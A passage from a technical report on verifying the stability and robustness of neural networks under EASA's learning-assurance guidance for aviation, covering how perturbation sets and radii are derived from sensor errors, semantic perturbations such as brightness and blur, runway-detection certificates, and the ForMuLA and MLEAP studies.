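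Formal methods do not appear under LM-12. The anticipated means of compliance is "verification cases", which the glossary does not define. For conventional airborne software, verification includes reviews and analyses as well as tests, so the term might well include a proof. But EASA uses the term loosely. LM-10 and IMP-11 both concern requirements-based testing, yet the text for LM-10 has "test cases" where the matching sentence for IMP-11 has "verification cases". An applicant who wants credit for certificates under LM-12 should therefore raise the matter early, most naturally in the plan for learning assurance, which details the proposed means of compliance for all the learning assurance objectives.

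### Robustness in adverse conditions

LM-13 covers singular points, edge and corner cases, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs. The anticipated means of compliance starts with test cases inside the ODD, for which EASA gives the computer vision examples of snow and fog.

A norm ball is a poor description of fog. If fog changes the grey level of a runway marking from 220 to 185 and that of the asphalt from 80 to 175, an L∞ ball around the clear image needs a radius of at least 95 to contain the foggy one. But a ball that large also contains an image in which both surfaces have a grey level of 150 and the marking is invisible. No useful network could keep its answer throughout that ball, so the certificate would fail even if the network handled fog perfectly.

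The developer has two other options. One is to model fog with a formula, the kind of proxy that ISO/IEC 24029 describes, and certify the network over a range of fog densities. The other is to photograph a runway in real fog and certify a small ball around that photograph. The second certificate shows that sensor noise does not change the network's answer on that image, which is useful for the edge cases in LM-12, but it does not show that the network answers correctly in fog, which LM-13 covers.

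Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, for example from another camera or another season. They can lie inside or outside the ODD's ranges. For inputs outside the ODD, a certificate may prove only that a wrong answer is stable, as with the taxiway that the network mistakes for a runway. The system needs to detect such inputs. Separate EASA objectives call for detecting out-of-distribution data and monitoring whether inputs stay within the ODD.

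Adversarial test cases do not derive from the requirements but may still upset the expected behaviour. For these cases, EASA anticipates that formal methods will be "a promising MOC with this objective", but adds that in the current state of research they appear to be limited to local evaluations. EASA gives the example of a tool, based on an optimisation method such as mixed-integer linear programming, that imitates an adversary by searching for inputs that make the network fail. The developer adds these inputs to the data and retrains the network. In the worked example, (0.45, 0.45) would be such an input.

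The same search can also prove that the perturbation set contains no adversarial input. EASA does not describe that outcome, but its general sentence about formal methods could cover it.

Retraining on counterexamples changes the network's weights, which voids every earlier certificate. It may also compromise the test set, since for safety-related applications EASA wants no data point in common between the test set and the data used in training. An adversarial image that differs from a test image by one grey level per pixel is not strictly the same data point, but training on it is in effect training on the test image. A developer can avoid this overlap by searching for counterexamples around training inputs and keeping the test inputs for the final proofs.

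Some attacks fall outside any small norm ball. The glossary's example of an attack on a network's inputs is projecting images onto a runway so that a landing assistant warns the pilot of an object there. The projection changes one patch of the input image by a large amount, so a certificate for small changes to all pixels gives no assurance against it.

### Generalisation bounds

In EASA's usage, generalisation also belongs to robustness. It means that the model performs as well on new data from the same distribution as it did during development. The generalisation gap G is the difference between the error on the development data and the expected error in operation. LM-04 calls for a quantified bound on this gap, and under LM-14 the applicant verifies the bound with the test data set and records the evidence. The bound takes the form

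P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the gap that the applicant can tolerate and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Neither symbol has the meaning it has in the stability formula.

One way to obtain such a bound comes from statistical learning theory. In the version that EASA quotes,

G < √((d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex the model family is. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, this gives a gap of up to 23 percentage points, which is no use for safety. To bring it down to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA accepts that the bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it does not rule out sharper ones in future.

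In the meantime, applicants can derive a bound from the test results. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity, but it requires a large test set. For one fixed network, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap at one percentage point with 95% confidence, given about 18,500 independent test examples.

A local certificate contributes nothing to LM-14, because the LM-14 bound is on average error over a distribution, and a certificate concerns neither averages nor correctness. An applicant who has met LM-14 still has to do all the work for LM-12 and LM-13, since a network could meet a tight bound and still have an adversarial input close to every test image, provided that such inputs hardly ever occur by chance.

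### Whether the verification is complete

Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete. This includes checking that the procedures and results are correct and that the verification covers all the requirements. The applicant should cover all pairs of ODD parameters when verifying performance, and the whole ODD when verifying stability.

If an ODD has ten parameters, each divided into four ranges, there are 45 pairs of parameters with 16 combinations each, or 720 pairwise combinations in total. A single test case covers 45 of them. Combining all ten parameters instead gives more than a million cells, and each cell may still contain infinitely many inputs.

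EASA does not define how to measure coverage of the whole ODD for stability. Taken literally, neither tests nor certificates around scattered test images can achieve such coverage, though proofs covering adjacent regions without gaps could do so when there are few inputs. It is unclear whether EASA means the phrase literally. LM-12 already applies to the whole ODD, and its anticipated means of compliance is a list of verification cases, which suggests that a well-spread selection may be enough.

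### The same questions for the inference model

IMP-09 repeats LM-12 almost word for word for the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. The applicant verifies that model's stability against fluctuations such as sensor noise throughout the ODD, in nominal cases and at singular points, edge cases and corner cases. Because conversion can change the trained model's arithmetic, the applicant needs either a certificate for the inference model or a certificate for the trained model with evidence under IMP-06 that the conversion preserved the certified property.

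IMP-10 is narrower than LM-13. Its test cases are out-of-distribution cases and edge or corner cases within the ODD, again with snow and fog as examples. It includes neither the adversarial cases of LM-13 nor formal methods. An applicant could therefore follow the anticipated means of compliance for IMP-10 without running an adversarial search on the version that flies.

IMP-12, the completeness check for this half of the W, also has a gap. It includes performance over all pairs of ODD parameters, as LM-16 does, but not coverage of the whole ODD for stability. IMP-09 still requires stability "throughout" the ODD. EASA gives no reason for either difference.

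### Where formal methods appear, and why

EASA names formal methods at three points in the learning and implementation objectives. It describes them as a promising means of compliance with LM-13. The introduction to inference model verification lists them as one way to check that the model's properties are preserved after conversion, alongside analysing the implementation and obtaining the same results on the same test data. For IMP-06, which also concerns whether those properties are preserved, EASA expects "specific verification methods" to be necessary and gives formal methods as an example. EASA does not make formal methods mandatory at any of these points, and it does not name them under LM-12 or IMP-09, the objectives that a local certificate fits best.

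This results from a change between Issue 01 and Issue 02 of the guidance. In Issue 01, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, published in December 2021, EASA included sensor noise in the robustness objective, along with snow, fog, adversarial inputs and out-of-distribution inputs, and the sentence about formal methods applied to all of them. In Issue 02, EASA made stability of the trained model a separate objective and moved sensor noise into it, but left the sentence about formal methods under robustness.

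| Subject | Issue 01 (2021) | Issue 02 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable levels for stability and robustness | Not in the LM-02 list | In the LM-02 list |
| Stability of the learning algorithm | LM-11, together with stability of the trained model | LM-11 |
| Sensor noise, trained model | LM-12, as robustness | LM-12, as stability |
| Adverse conditions, trained model | LM-12 | LM-13 |
| Formal methods, trained model | LM-12 | LM-13 |
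| Check of the generalisation bounds | LM-13 | LM-14 |
| Stability over the whole ODD | No explicit demand | LM-12 and LM-16 |
| Sensor noise, inference model | IMP-08 | IMP-09 |
| Adverse conditions, inference model | IMP-08, including adversarial cases | IMP-10, without adversarial cases |

The omission under LM-12 therefore looks like a result of the reorganisation, and probably does not mean that EASA considers proofs unsuitable for sensor noise. This is an inference, so an applicant cannot build a compliance case on it. Because of the renumbering, "LM-12" means robustness in research papers that cite Issue 01 and stability in those that cite Issue 02.

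The example of searching for adversarial inputs and retraining on them is new in Issue 02. EASA's comment that formal methods appear to be limited to local evaluations dates from 2021 and was still there in 2024.

### Assurance level, AI level and later changes

For each objective, EASA indicates by assurance level whether the applicant should satisfy it with independence, should satisfy it, or may decide whether to satisfy it. Independence means that someone other than the developers of an item also evaluates it. EASA will not initially accept items at level A or B, so in practice only levels C and D matter for airborne equipment.

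EASA is limiting unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to level D at first, partly because generalisation bounds may be harder to provide for it. This suggests that EASA expects less from applicants on these bounds at level D. If a developer later wants to use a level D model at level C, the applicant has to work out which further objectives apply and produce any missing evidence, if necessary by reverse engineering.

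The AI level is a separate scale that describes how work is divided between the system and the human. Level 1 systems assist a human. Level 2, which EASA (2024) added in Issue 02, covers human-AI teaming, in which the system makes decisions automatically under human oversight. A Level 1 application can still be safety-critical, so a low AI level does not justify weak evidence of stability. The wording of LM-11 to LM-14 does not depend on the AI level.

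Some of the work must be repeated when an approved model changes. If a function approved for one airport is to serve another, LM-11 to LM-14, IMP-09 and IMP-10 apply again. The old certificates still hold if the weights are the same, but they cover only neighbourhoods of inputs from the old airport, so the applicant needs evidence for the new part of the domain. If only the onboard computer changes, EASA expects no change under LM-11 to LM-14, so the applicant can take credit for the earlier evidence, but IMP-09 and IMP-10 apply again to the new version.

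EASA also allows for cases where an applicant cannot fully meet an objective. For example, a verifier might prove stability at most of the chosen inputs but run out of time on the rest. Under a separate objective, SRM-01, the applicant then decides whether the remaining risk requires an extra layer of protection. This could be a monitor that checks the network's output in flight and switches to a conventional backup system when the output looks wrong. Under EASA's guidance, such a layer can compensate for incomplete learning assurance but not for an incomplete safety assessment.

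## How perturbation sets and radii are chosen

Neither ISO/IEC nor EASA prescribes a radius, so the applicant has to derive one. To do so, the applicant names the disturbance, bounds it in physical units, converts the bound into a range of network inputs, sets how much the output may change, and justifies each number. The steps are easiest to follow for a network whose inputs are physical quantities.

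### From sensor errors to a box

Consider a network that estimates an airliner's fuel flow from its altitude and airspeed. The figures here are illustrative. Engineers bound the measurement error at 75 ft for altitude and 5 kt for airspeed. The network's inputs are scaled from 0 to 1 over a range of 40,000 ft for altitude and 400 kt for airspeed. In scaled units, the bounds are 75/40,000 = 0.001875 and 5/400 = 0.0125.

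An L∞ ball has one radius for all inputs. Covering a 5 kt airspeed error requires a radius of 0.0125, which also lets the altitude vary by 0.0125 × 40,000 = 500 ft. The developer would then have to prove stability against altitude errors more than six times the altimeter's tolerance. A radius of 0.001875 matches the altimeter's tolerance but covers only 0.75 kt of airspeed error.

A box with one width per input avoids the problem. It allows 75 ft of altitude error and 5 kt of airspeed error, and a verifier that stores one interval per input can handle it as easily as a ball.

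The next step is to set the tolerated output change, δ. Suppose the true fuel flow is 2,400 kg/h and the system that uses the estimate can accept an error of 2%, or 48 kg/h. If the network's error reaches 36 kg/h even with perfect inputs, 12 kg/h is left for sensor error, so δ = 12 kg/h. Suppose also that near the test input the estimate changes by 3 kg/h per 100 ft and by 1.5 kg/h per knot.

| Perturbation set | Altitude error | Airspeed error | Largest output change | Result for δ = 12 kg/h |
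|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball, radius 0.0125 | 500 ft | 5 kt | 22.5 kg/h | counterexample |
| L∞ ball, radius 0.001875 | 75 ft | 0.75 kt | 3.4 kg/h | proof, but for too little airspeed error |
| Box | 75 ft | 5 kt | 9.8 kg/h | proof |

The counterexample in the first row depends on an altitude error that the sensor does not make, so retraining the network to remove it would be wasted effort.

The same box would be an ℓ∞ ball if the developer measured each input in multiples of its tolerance. A scaled radius therefore can't be interpreted without the scaling. If the developer divided altitude by a standard deviation of 10,000 ft instead of the range, 75 ft would become 0.0075. A compliance file should also give the widths in feet and knots.

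The last step, justifying each number, often changes the earlier steps. For example, a sensor's specified tolerance may not include delay. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 ft per minute gains 33 ft in a second, so if the altitude reading can be one second old, the width has to grow from 75 to 108 ft.

Errors may also be linked. On many aircraft, the altimeter and airspeed indicator share a static pressure source, and if the sensed pressure is too low, both readings are too high. The box also includes the corner where the altitude reading is too high and the airspeed reading too low. Including this corner is sound but makes the proof harder. If the proof fails only there, the developer can exclude it with an extra constraint, provided no other fault can produce that combination.

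### Camera noise and the 8/255 convention

When a network processes camera images, each pixel value is an input. Pixel values in an 8-bit image range from 0 to 255, and developers usually divide them by 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels in either direction. This radius became a convention in research on adversarial attacks, especially on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square. Researchers needed a common radius to compare attacks and defences, and a person still sees the same object after changes of this size.

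Sensor noise depends on the light, the exposure and the amplification, so a radius that is more than large enough at noon may be too small at dusk. The 8/255 radius is not derived from any particular camera, so an applicant who uses it for a runway camera still has to show that the camera's noise stays within eight intensity levels.

When a radius is derived from measured noise, one that covers the noise in a single pixel can be too small for a whole image. Suppose the noise in each pixel is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one grey level. A single pixel stays within three levels 99.7% of the time, but all 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 image do so only about 6% of the time. A radius of four levels contains 94% of the noisy images, and a radius of five contains 99.9%. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 values, a radius of five levels contains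 only 89%. Because a normal distribution has no upper limit, some noisy images will fall outside any radius, and the safety assessment has to account for them.

The ball also contains images that random noise will practically never produce, such as one in which every pixel changes by the full five levels in whichever direction most degrades the network's output. Such a counterexample shows that the network is not robust over the whole ball, but it is little help in estimating how often noise would cause errors in flight.

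### Brightness and contrast

If a cloud covers the sun and every pixel darkens by 25 levels, the new image lies far outside the 8/255 ball. The picture is still almost the same, and the change should not affect a useful network. As with fog, an L∞ ball large enough to contain the darkened image would also contain many unrealistic images.

The alternative is a semantic perturbation set, which the developer describes by a physically meaningful parameter such as brightness, blur or angle. For brightness, the set is

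x′ = x + b, with the same b for every pixel and |b| ≤ β.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, give a simple way to pass this set to an ordinary verifier. They add a layer in front of the network with one extra input, b, which is connected to every pixel with weight 1. The image's pixels stay fixed and b varies between −β and β, so the verifier's input is an ordinary box that has nonzero width only along b.

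They applied the method to an Airbus prototype that sorts small greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. The verifier was Marabou. The table covers the 1,097 images whose overall analysis did not time out, though individual queries could still be inconclusive.

| Perturbation | In grey levels | Proof | Counterexample | No conclusion |
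|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | about 25 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | about 128 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise (L∞), up to 0.05 | about 13 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise (L∞), up to 0.1 | about 25 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

At the same size of change, about 25 levels, the verifier certified 1,073 images against brightness changes and 14 against noise. The 1,073 images are 98% of those in the table, 94% of those correctly classified and 80% of the whole test set.

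Contrast works similarly. A factor c, between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, scales each pixel's distance from a fixed mean grey level. Elboher and colleagues certified 1,103 of the 1,145 correctly classified images for γ = 0.1 and 839 for γ = 0.5. Because c multiplies the pixel values, the developer has to build a separate network for each image, and adding noise would require multiplying two unknowns, which most verifiers cannot handle.

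The brightness formula leaves out saturation. A pixel at level 240 that brightens by 25 reaches 265 in the formula, but an 8-bit camera stops at 255. For large shifts, the certified set therefore contains images the camera cannot produce and omits the saturated images it would produce. A developer can correct this by adding one layer, because 255 − ReLU(255 − x) equals x up to 255 and stays at 255 above it. A similar unit handles the lower limit.

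### Blur and camera motion

Blur is harder because the pixel values do not depend linearly on its width. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study on a network that detects wildfires, starts from the sensor manufacturer's blur function, which has four parameters: two for the target's offset, one for the spread of the blur and one for the target's intensity. The function is too nonlinear for the verifier, so the developers trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The verifier then searches over the four parameters.

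The perturbation set has a clear origin because the manufacturer knows how the sensor blurs. However, the proof covers only an approximation of that blur, and *veriFIRE* treats the approximation error as negligible compared with sensor noise. For a strict guarantee, the developer would have to bound that error over the whole parameter range and enlarge the set to include it, because the error may be larger between sampled points than at them.

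Camera motion changes pixel values even more abruptly. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a yaw of half a degree moves the centre of the picture by 1,000 × tan 0.5°, or about 9 pixels. Along the edge of a runway marking, a strip of pixels changes from marking to asphalt, which poses the same problem for an L∞ ball as fog does.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel et al., 2026) shows how to certify a network over the angle itself. Its authors work at Joby Aviation, which develops electric aircraft, and Safe Intelligence, a verification company. For each pixel of the moved image, their method uses the camera's geometry to calculate where that pixel was in the original, then interpolates between the neighbouring pixels there. This gives a curve of pixel value against angle. In the paper's stop sign example, one pixel goes from black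 to white to grey as the yaw increases from 0 to 10 degrees.

A verifier needs straight lines above and below this curve. The method fits the lines at sample angles, but the curve might cross them in between. It therefore calculates a limit on how fast the curve can rise or fall, uses that limit to bound the worst possible crossing, and moves the lines outwards by that amount. The lines then bound the curve at every angle in the range. Durand and colleagues report bounds up to 7% tighter than those of earlier work, with run times up to 89% shorter.

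The method covers changes in the camera's angle and position, but it handles position changes only when the scene is nearly flat and unobstructed. A runway meets this condition better than an apron full of parked aircraft.

The range of angles should come from the way the aircraft flies. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, justify their camera roll ranges this way, with 0 to 5 degrees for ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, 10 to 15 degrees for heavy turbulence and tight approach manoeuvres, and 20 to 30 degrees for extreme conditions. They stop at 30 degrees because airliners rarely bank further in standard operations. The 5 degrees in ISO/IEC's rotated car example would cover only the mildest of these cases.

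Theau and Ducoffe search for the worst angle instead of proving a bound. Their method divides the range of angles and contrasts into rectangles and concentrates on those that might contain the worst case. Within ten iterations it sets aside more than 80% of the search space. Any failure it finds gives the applicant a counterexample, but finding none does not provide a certificate, because the method guarantees convergence only in the limit and only if the error changes continuously. The standard gradient-based attack did worse than random sampling, so a failed attack should not be taken as evidence of stability.

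Rotating an image also leaves its corners empty, because the scenery that belongs there was outside the original frame. Theau and Ducoffe fill them with a mirror image of the edge. Any filling is a guess, so the developer should check that the result does not depend on it.

### Certificates for runway detection

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) replaces the "same label" property with one suited to a runway detector, which outputs a bounding box. The new property requires the intersection over union (IoU) to stay at or above 0.5 throughout the perturbation set. IoU is the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap, divided by their combined area, counting the overlap once. Unlike the usual form of local robustness, this property also requires the output to be approximately correct, because it compares the prediction with the runway's true position.

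In the proof, a verifier first computes an interval for each of the four box coordinates, and the method then finds the lowest IoU of any box within those intervals. Cohen and colleagues tested a small network on 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, taken from LARD, a dataset for runway detection during approach and landing. The images show the runway from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away.

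| Perturbation | Share of boxes certified at increasing parameter values |
|---|---|
| Noise (L∞) | 97.2% at 0.0004; 75.0% at 0.0006; 27.8% at 0.0008 |
| Brightness | 94.4% at 0.004; 86.1% at 0.006; 66.7% at 0.008 |
| Contrast | 82.5% at 0.01; 58.8% at 0.02; 38.1% at 0.03 |

If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.008 is about two grey levels, and noise of 0.0008 is about a fifth of one level. An 8-bit camera makes rounding errors of up to half a level. The certified noise is therefore smaller than the camera's rounding error, so no applicant could derive such a radius from a sensor specification.

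The percentages also depend heavily on the verifier. At noise of 0.0004, the share was 97.2% when Cohen and colleagues computed the IoU bounds exactly and 25.0% when they used ordinary interval arithmetic for that step. The network, images and radius were the same in both cases.

The threshold of 0.5 is a standard value in computer vision, not a landing requirement. A box of the right size can slide sideways by a third of its width before the IoU falls to 0.5. For a runway 45 m wide, seen straight on, that is about 15 m at the near end. The smallest runways in these images cover about 70 pixels, so their boxes can slide less than 3 pixels. This may partly explain why the certified bounds were worst when the aircraft was far away. Cohen and colleagues leave open the distance at which a detector should be stable and the threshold to use. A developer would have to derive both from how the landing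 system uses the box.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger network, a Boeing prototype with about two million parameters. It locates 16 points on the runway, from which a geometric calculation derives the aircraft's position and orientation. The verifier checked that none of the 16 points moves to another pixel, using 20 images and a limit of three hours per problem. For brightness changes of up to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, it certified 16 images and found counterexamples for the other 4. For noise of 0.00000001, it certified all 20. For noise of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, it certified none, found 8 counterexamples and ran out of time on 12.

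Some of this fragility comes from letting the whole image vary. When Kouvaros and colleagues allowed noise only in a square around each key point, they certified all the images at a radius of 0.01 for squares of size 2, and none for squares of size 64. The smaller set could represent dirt on a small part of the lens, but the applicant would have to show that dirt affects an area of that size.

A landing system may use a detector and a key-point network in sequence. Cohen and colleagues combine the two sets of results by taking the smaller radius for each perturbation, which they call a naive combination. For noise, the detector's radius is 0.0002 and the key-point network's is 0.00000001, so the combined radius is 0.00000001. Even this smaller radius does not prove that the whole chain is robust, because the key-point network receives an image cropped around the detector's box. If noise moves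 the box by one pixel, the crop changes by far more than the certified noise.

Theau and Ducoffe avoid this gap by measuring the error at the end of the chain, in the aircraft's estimated position. They set the limit at 1,000 m, which is far too loose for a landing, but the median position error of their detector and a standard solver was already about 201 m without any perturbation. With a limit of 100 m, more than half the images would fail before any camera roll was applied. If a system misses the tolerance on the unperturbed image, the applicant has to improve its accuracy, because changing the perturbation set will not help.

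### Whether norm balls model real disturbances

Researchers have long criticized norm balls as artificial. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a set of attacker rules in a security context should give at least one realistic example that motivates those rules. Such an example is hard to find for an L∞ ball around a runway image. An attacker who can adjust every pixel separately already controls the data link from the camera and has no reason to limit each change to eight levels. The attack in EASA's example, an image projected onto the runway, falls outside any small ball.

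Durand and colleagues raise two objections that apply even when there is no attacker. A small ball does not contain the images that camera motion produces, and a ball large enough to contain them includes so many others that the verifier's bounds become too loose to prove anything. Theau and Ducoffe likewise reject abstract pixel noise as a test for a landing system and use rotation and contrast instead.

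Norm balls are defensible for some uses. Thermal and electronic noise acts on each pixel separately, and EASA uses sensor noise as its example of the fluctuations in its stability objective. Durand and colleagues accept that a norm ball can capture noise and small changes in brightness or hue. A norm ball also requires no model of the disturbance, because the guarantee covers every input inside the ball, whatever the cause, whereas a semantic set covers only the inputs its formula produces.

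Semantic sets are also very thin. The brightness set is a line segment in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and a real photograph taken in dimmer light will almost never lie exactly on it, because the noise will differ too. A realistic set needs both brightness and noise, and Elboher and colleagues tested that combination by letting the pixels vary as well as b. Adding noise up to 0.05 to brightness changes up to 0.1 reduced the number of certified images from 1,073 to 194. With noise alone the number was 235, so almost all of the loss came from the noise. The high figures for brightness alone partly reflect how little the set contains.

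It is sensible for an applicant to use a semantic parameter for each disturbance with a known formula, plus a small box for the accompanying noise. The box should be no larger than the measured noise requires, since a radius of 0.05, or 13 levels, may be too severe for a good camera. A shared radius such as 8/255 has little value as regulatory evidence because the regulator needs to know whether one system meets its own requirement, not how it ranks against others.

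### A fixed radius or the largest certified one

When the radius is fixed in advance, the verifier checks whether the network meets the requirement at each chosen input, which ISO/IEC call a closed-end question. A regulator cannot tell from the result whether an image barely passed or passed by a large margin.

The alternative is to search for the largest radius the verifier can certify. This takes many queries, but a proof at one radius also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample at one radius rules out every larger one. Elboher and colleagues used this to skip nearly 60% of their queries. The results show where the network is weak, for example at long range or in low contrast, and help a developer decide which data to collect next.

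The largest certified radius does not by itself show that a requirement is met, though. Kouvaros and colleagues chose their ranges to include the point where verification starts to produce counterexamples instead of proofs. This is a reasonable way to study a network, but it does not show whether the certified range is large enough for a landing. If an applicant ran such a search and then adopted the result as the requirement, the network would automatically pass. EASA expects applicants to set acceptable levels before training, which guards against this.

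Averages can also hide failures. Suppose the requirement is two grey levels, and a verifier certifies nine images up to nine levels and the tenth up to half a level. The average is 8.15 levels, about four times the requirement, but one image has no certificate at the required radius. The applicant should report the result for each input and explain every shortfall, including whether the verifier found a counterexample or ran out of time.

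With several parameters, there may be no single largest radius. A network might tolerate a lot of noise when brightness changes little, or the reverse, so the limit is a boundary across combinations of values. A compromise is to fix several nested ranges beforehand. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for driving, with brightness from 80% to 120% of the original, then 60% to 140%, then 50% to 150%. An aviation applicant could tie each range to a condition in the ODD, as Theau and Ducoffe do with roll angles. The applicant could then require a proof for the ordinary conditions and report how far the proofs extend into the extreme ones.

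For regression, the applicant can also keep the perturbation set fixed and report the largest output change. In the fuel-flow example, the sensor tolerances stay at 75 ft and 5 kt, and the verifier shows that the output changes by at most 9.8 kg/h, below the permitted 12 kg/h. A regulator can judge the remaining margin of 2.2 kg/h more easily than a distance in scaled inputs because it is in the units of the safety assessment.

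## What the two EASA-backed studies tested and found

EASA has backed two studies of formal methods for neural networks in aviation. EASA and Collins Aerospace carried out ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) and released their report in April 2023. EASA commissioned MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) from three outside organisations, which delivered their final report in May 2024. ForMuLA demonstrates the methods on one application, predicting how long a bearing will last. MLEAP covers three applications, and deals with data quality and generalisation as well as robustness.

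### ForMuLA's bearing-life network

The remaining useful life of a part is how long it can stay in service before it fails or needs replacement. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates this time for mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. An airline replaces a sound bearing early if the estimate is too low, and leaves a worn one in the aircraft if it is too high.

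Collins also released the estimator as a public test problem for verification tools. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) implemented it as a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of its input. They wrote its requirements as mathematical properties and published the networks, the test data and a procedure for generating more properties, so anyone with a verifier can repeat the analysis.

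The problem is also part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists three versions of the network, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Each input is typically one measurement at one moment, so a network that reads 20 quantities at 20 successive moments has 400 inputs. All three versions use ReLU units and return a single number.

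These figures come from the public benchmark, and ForMuLA's own tests may have used other settings. In its project summary, EASA reports "concrete evidence" on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but does not give the number of proofs, counterexamples or timeouts.

### Stability, monotonicity and expected ranges

For stability, the benchmark starts from a randomly picked test point and allows 2 to 16 inputs to vary by 5% to 40%, with the rest fixed. The perturbation set is a box with nonzero width along only those inputs, which make up between 0.25% (2 of 800) and 4% (16 of 400) of the total.

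Such a box can represent a few bad readings, but not ordinary sensor noise, which affects every reading. It also cannot represent a miscalibrated sensor, which distorts all its readings in the time window. If the window holds 20 readings per sensor, one such fault changes 20 inputs. An applicant who copied the benchmark's settings would therefore miss the kind of fluctuation named in EASA's stability objective.

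Kaulen and colleagues also do not say what the percentages are relative to. For a sensor that reads 50 °C on a scale from 0 to 200 °C, 10% of the reading is 5 °C and 10% of the scale is 20 °C. A 40% change is more like a fault than noise. If the bearing really has deteriorated that much, the estimate should change, so a tight tolerance at that radius would be the wrong requirement.

Monotonicity means that the estimated life should not go up when the signs of wear increase. The benchmark checks this for shifts of 5% to 20% from a test point. If stronger vibration raises an estimate from 300 hours to 310, and the tolerance is 20 hours, the network passes the stability check but fails the monotonicity check.

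A network that estimated 300 hours for every bearing would pass both, because its output never changes. It would fail the benchmark's if-then properties, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. For instance, the estimate might have to be below 100 hours when vibration is strong and temperature is high. An if-then property covers a whole region of inputs instead of the surroundings of one test point. It can also show that an estimate is wrong, because the expected range comes from knowledge of bearings and not from the network.

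### The objectives ForMuLA addresses, and its caveats

In ForMuLA, EASA lists three uses of formal methods: assessing a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. In Issue 02's numbering, stability corresponds to LM-12 and IMP-09, and robustness to LM-13 and IMP-10. Intended behaviour is closest to the requirements-based testing in LM-10 and IMP-11.

EASA also mentioned the stability of the learning algorithm when it announced the report, probably because LM-11 in Issue 01 covered both the learning algorithm and the trained model.

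An applicant who wants credit under LM-12 could cite ForMuLA when proposing certificates in the plan for learning assurance. Issue 02, which EASA published eleven months after ForMuLA, does not name formal methods under that objective. But EASA had already backed ForMuLA, which used formal methods to assess stability, and this supports the view that the omission resulted from reorganising the text.

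The report would be a limited precedent. EASA says it recommends no specific methods or tools and is meant to "motivate opportunities from a theoretical perspective". EASA also names scalability as the main challenge and calls for more research on networks with many inputs.

Cofer, who presented the project for Collins a month after its release, thinks networks with a simple ODD can meet the full set of assurance objectives, but those with a complex ODD cannot yet. By "simple" he means a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, and he excludes images. The bearing-life network does not process images, but its 400 inputs are not a small number, so it falls between his two categories.

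### MLEAP's three applications

MLEAP was a two-year project funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis. EASA wanted the project to identify concrete means of compliance for its learning assurance objectives, and supplied ForMuLA's results as input to the task on robustness and stability.

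Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, the executive summary, describe the three applications:

- A speech-to-text system transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions. The target is a word error rate of 10%, regardless of accent, noise and speaking speed.
- A visual inspection system looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- A collision avoidance system for drones, ACAS Xu, uses neural networks to reproduce a large lookup table of manoeuvres.

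Two of the three systems had trouble with accuracy before robustness became the main question. In EASA's full report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the consortium describes a considerable gap between the existing models' performance and the targets. The speech models still made too many errors after further training on Airbus recordings. The inspection system had too little training data for the size of its network, and its detector could not determine how severe the damage was. A newer model that outlines each defect reached about 95%.

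The collision avoidance networks performed better, but the test counted any manoeuvre that differed from the lookup table as an error, even if it avoided the collision. A proof that the network always agrees with the table would therefore not prove that the drones stay apart.

### Where MLEAP applied formal tools

The consortium first tried formal methods on open-source examples from the space, automotive and healthcare sectors. It compared abstract domains by counting how many stability proofs succeeded with each one at each level of perturbation. An abstract domain is the kind of shape that abstract interpretation uses to enclose the values a network can produce. Interval arithmetic uses boxes, while zonotopes, which are shapes built from line segments, also capture how values depend on each other.

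The choice of abstract domain can decide whether a proof succeeds. In the worked example, for radii ε up to 0.3, boxes give a lower bound of 0.8 − 3ε on the margin. A zonotope gives the exact minimum, 0.8 − 2ε, because it keeps the link between h1 and h2. At a radius of 0.28, the box bound is −0.04 and the zonotope bound is 0.24, so only the zonotope gives a certificate. The number of successful proofs therefore depends on the abstract domain as well as the network.

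For a convolutional network, the consortium used semantic perturbation sets modelled on radiation and on halos.

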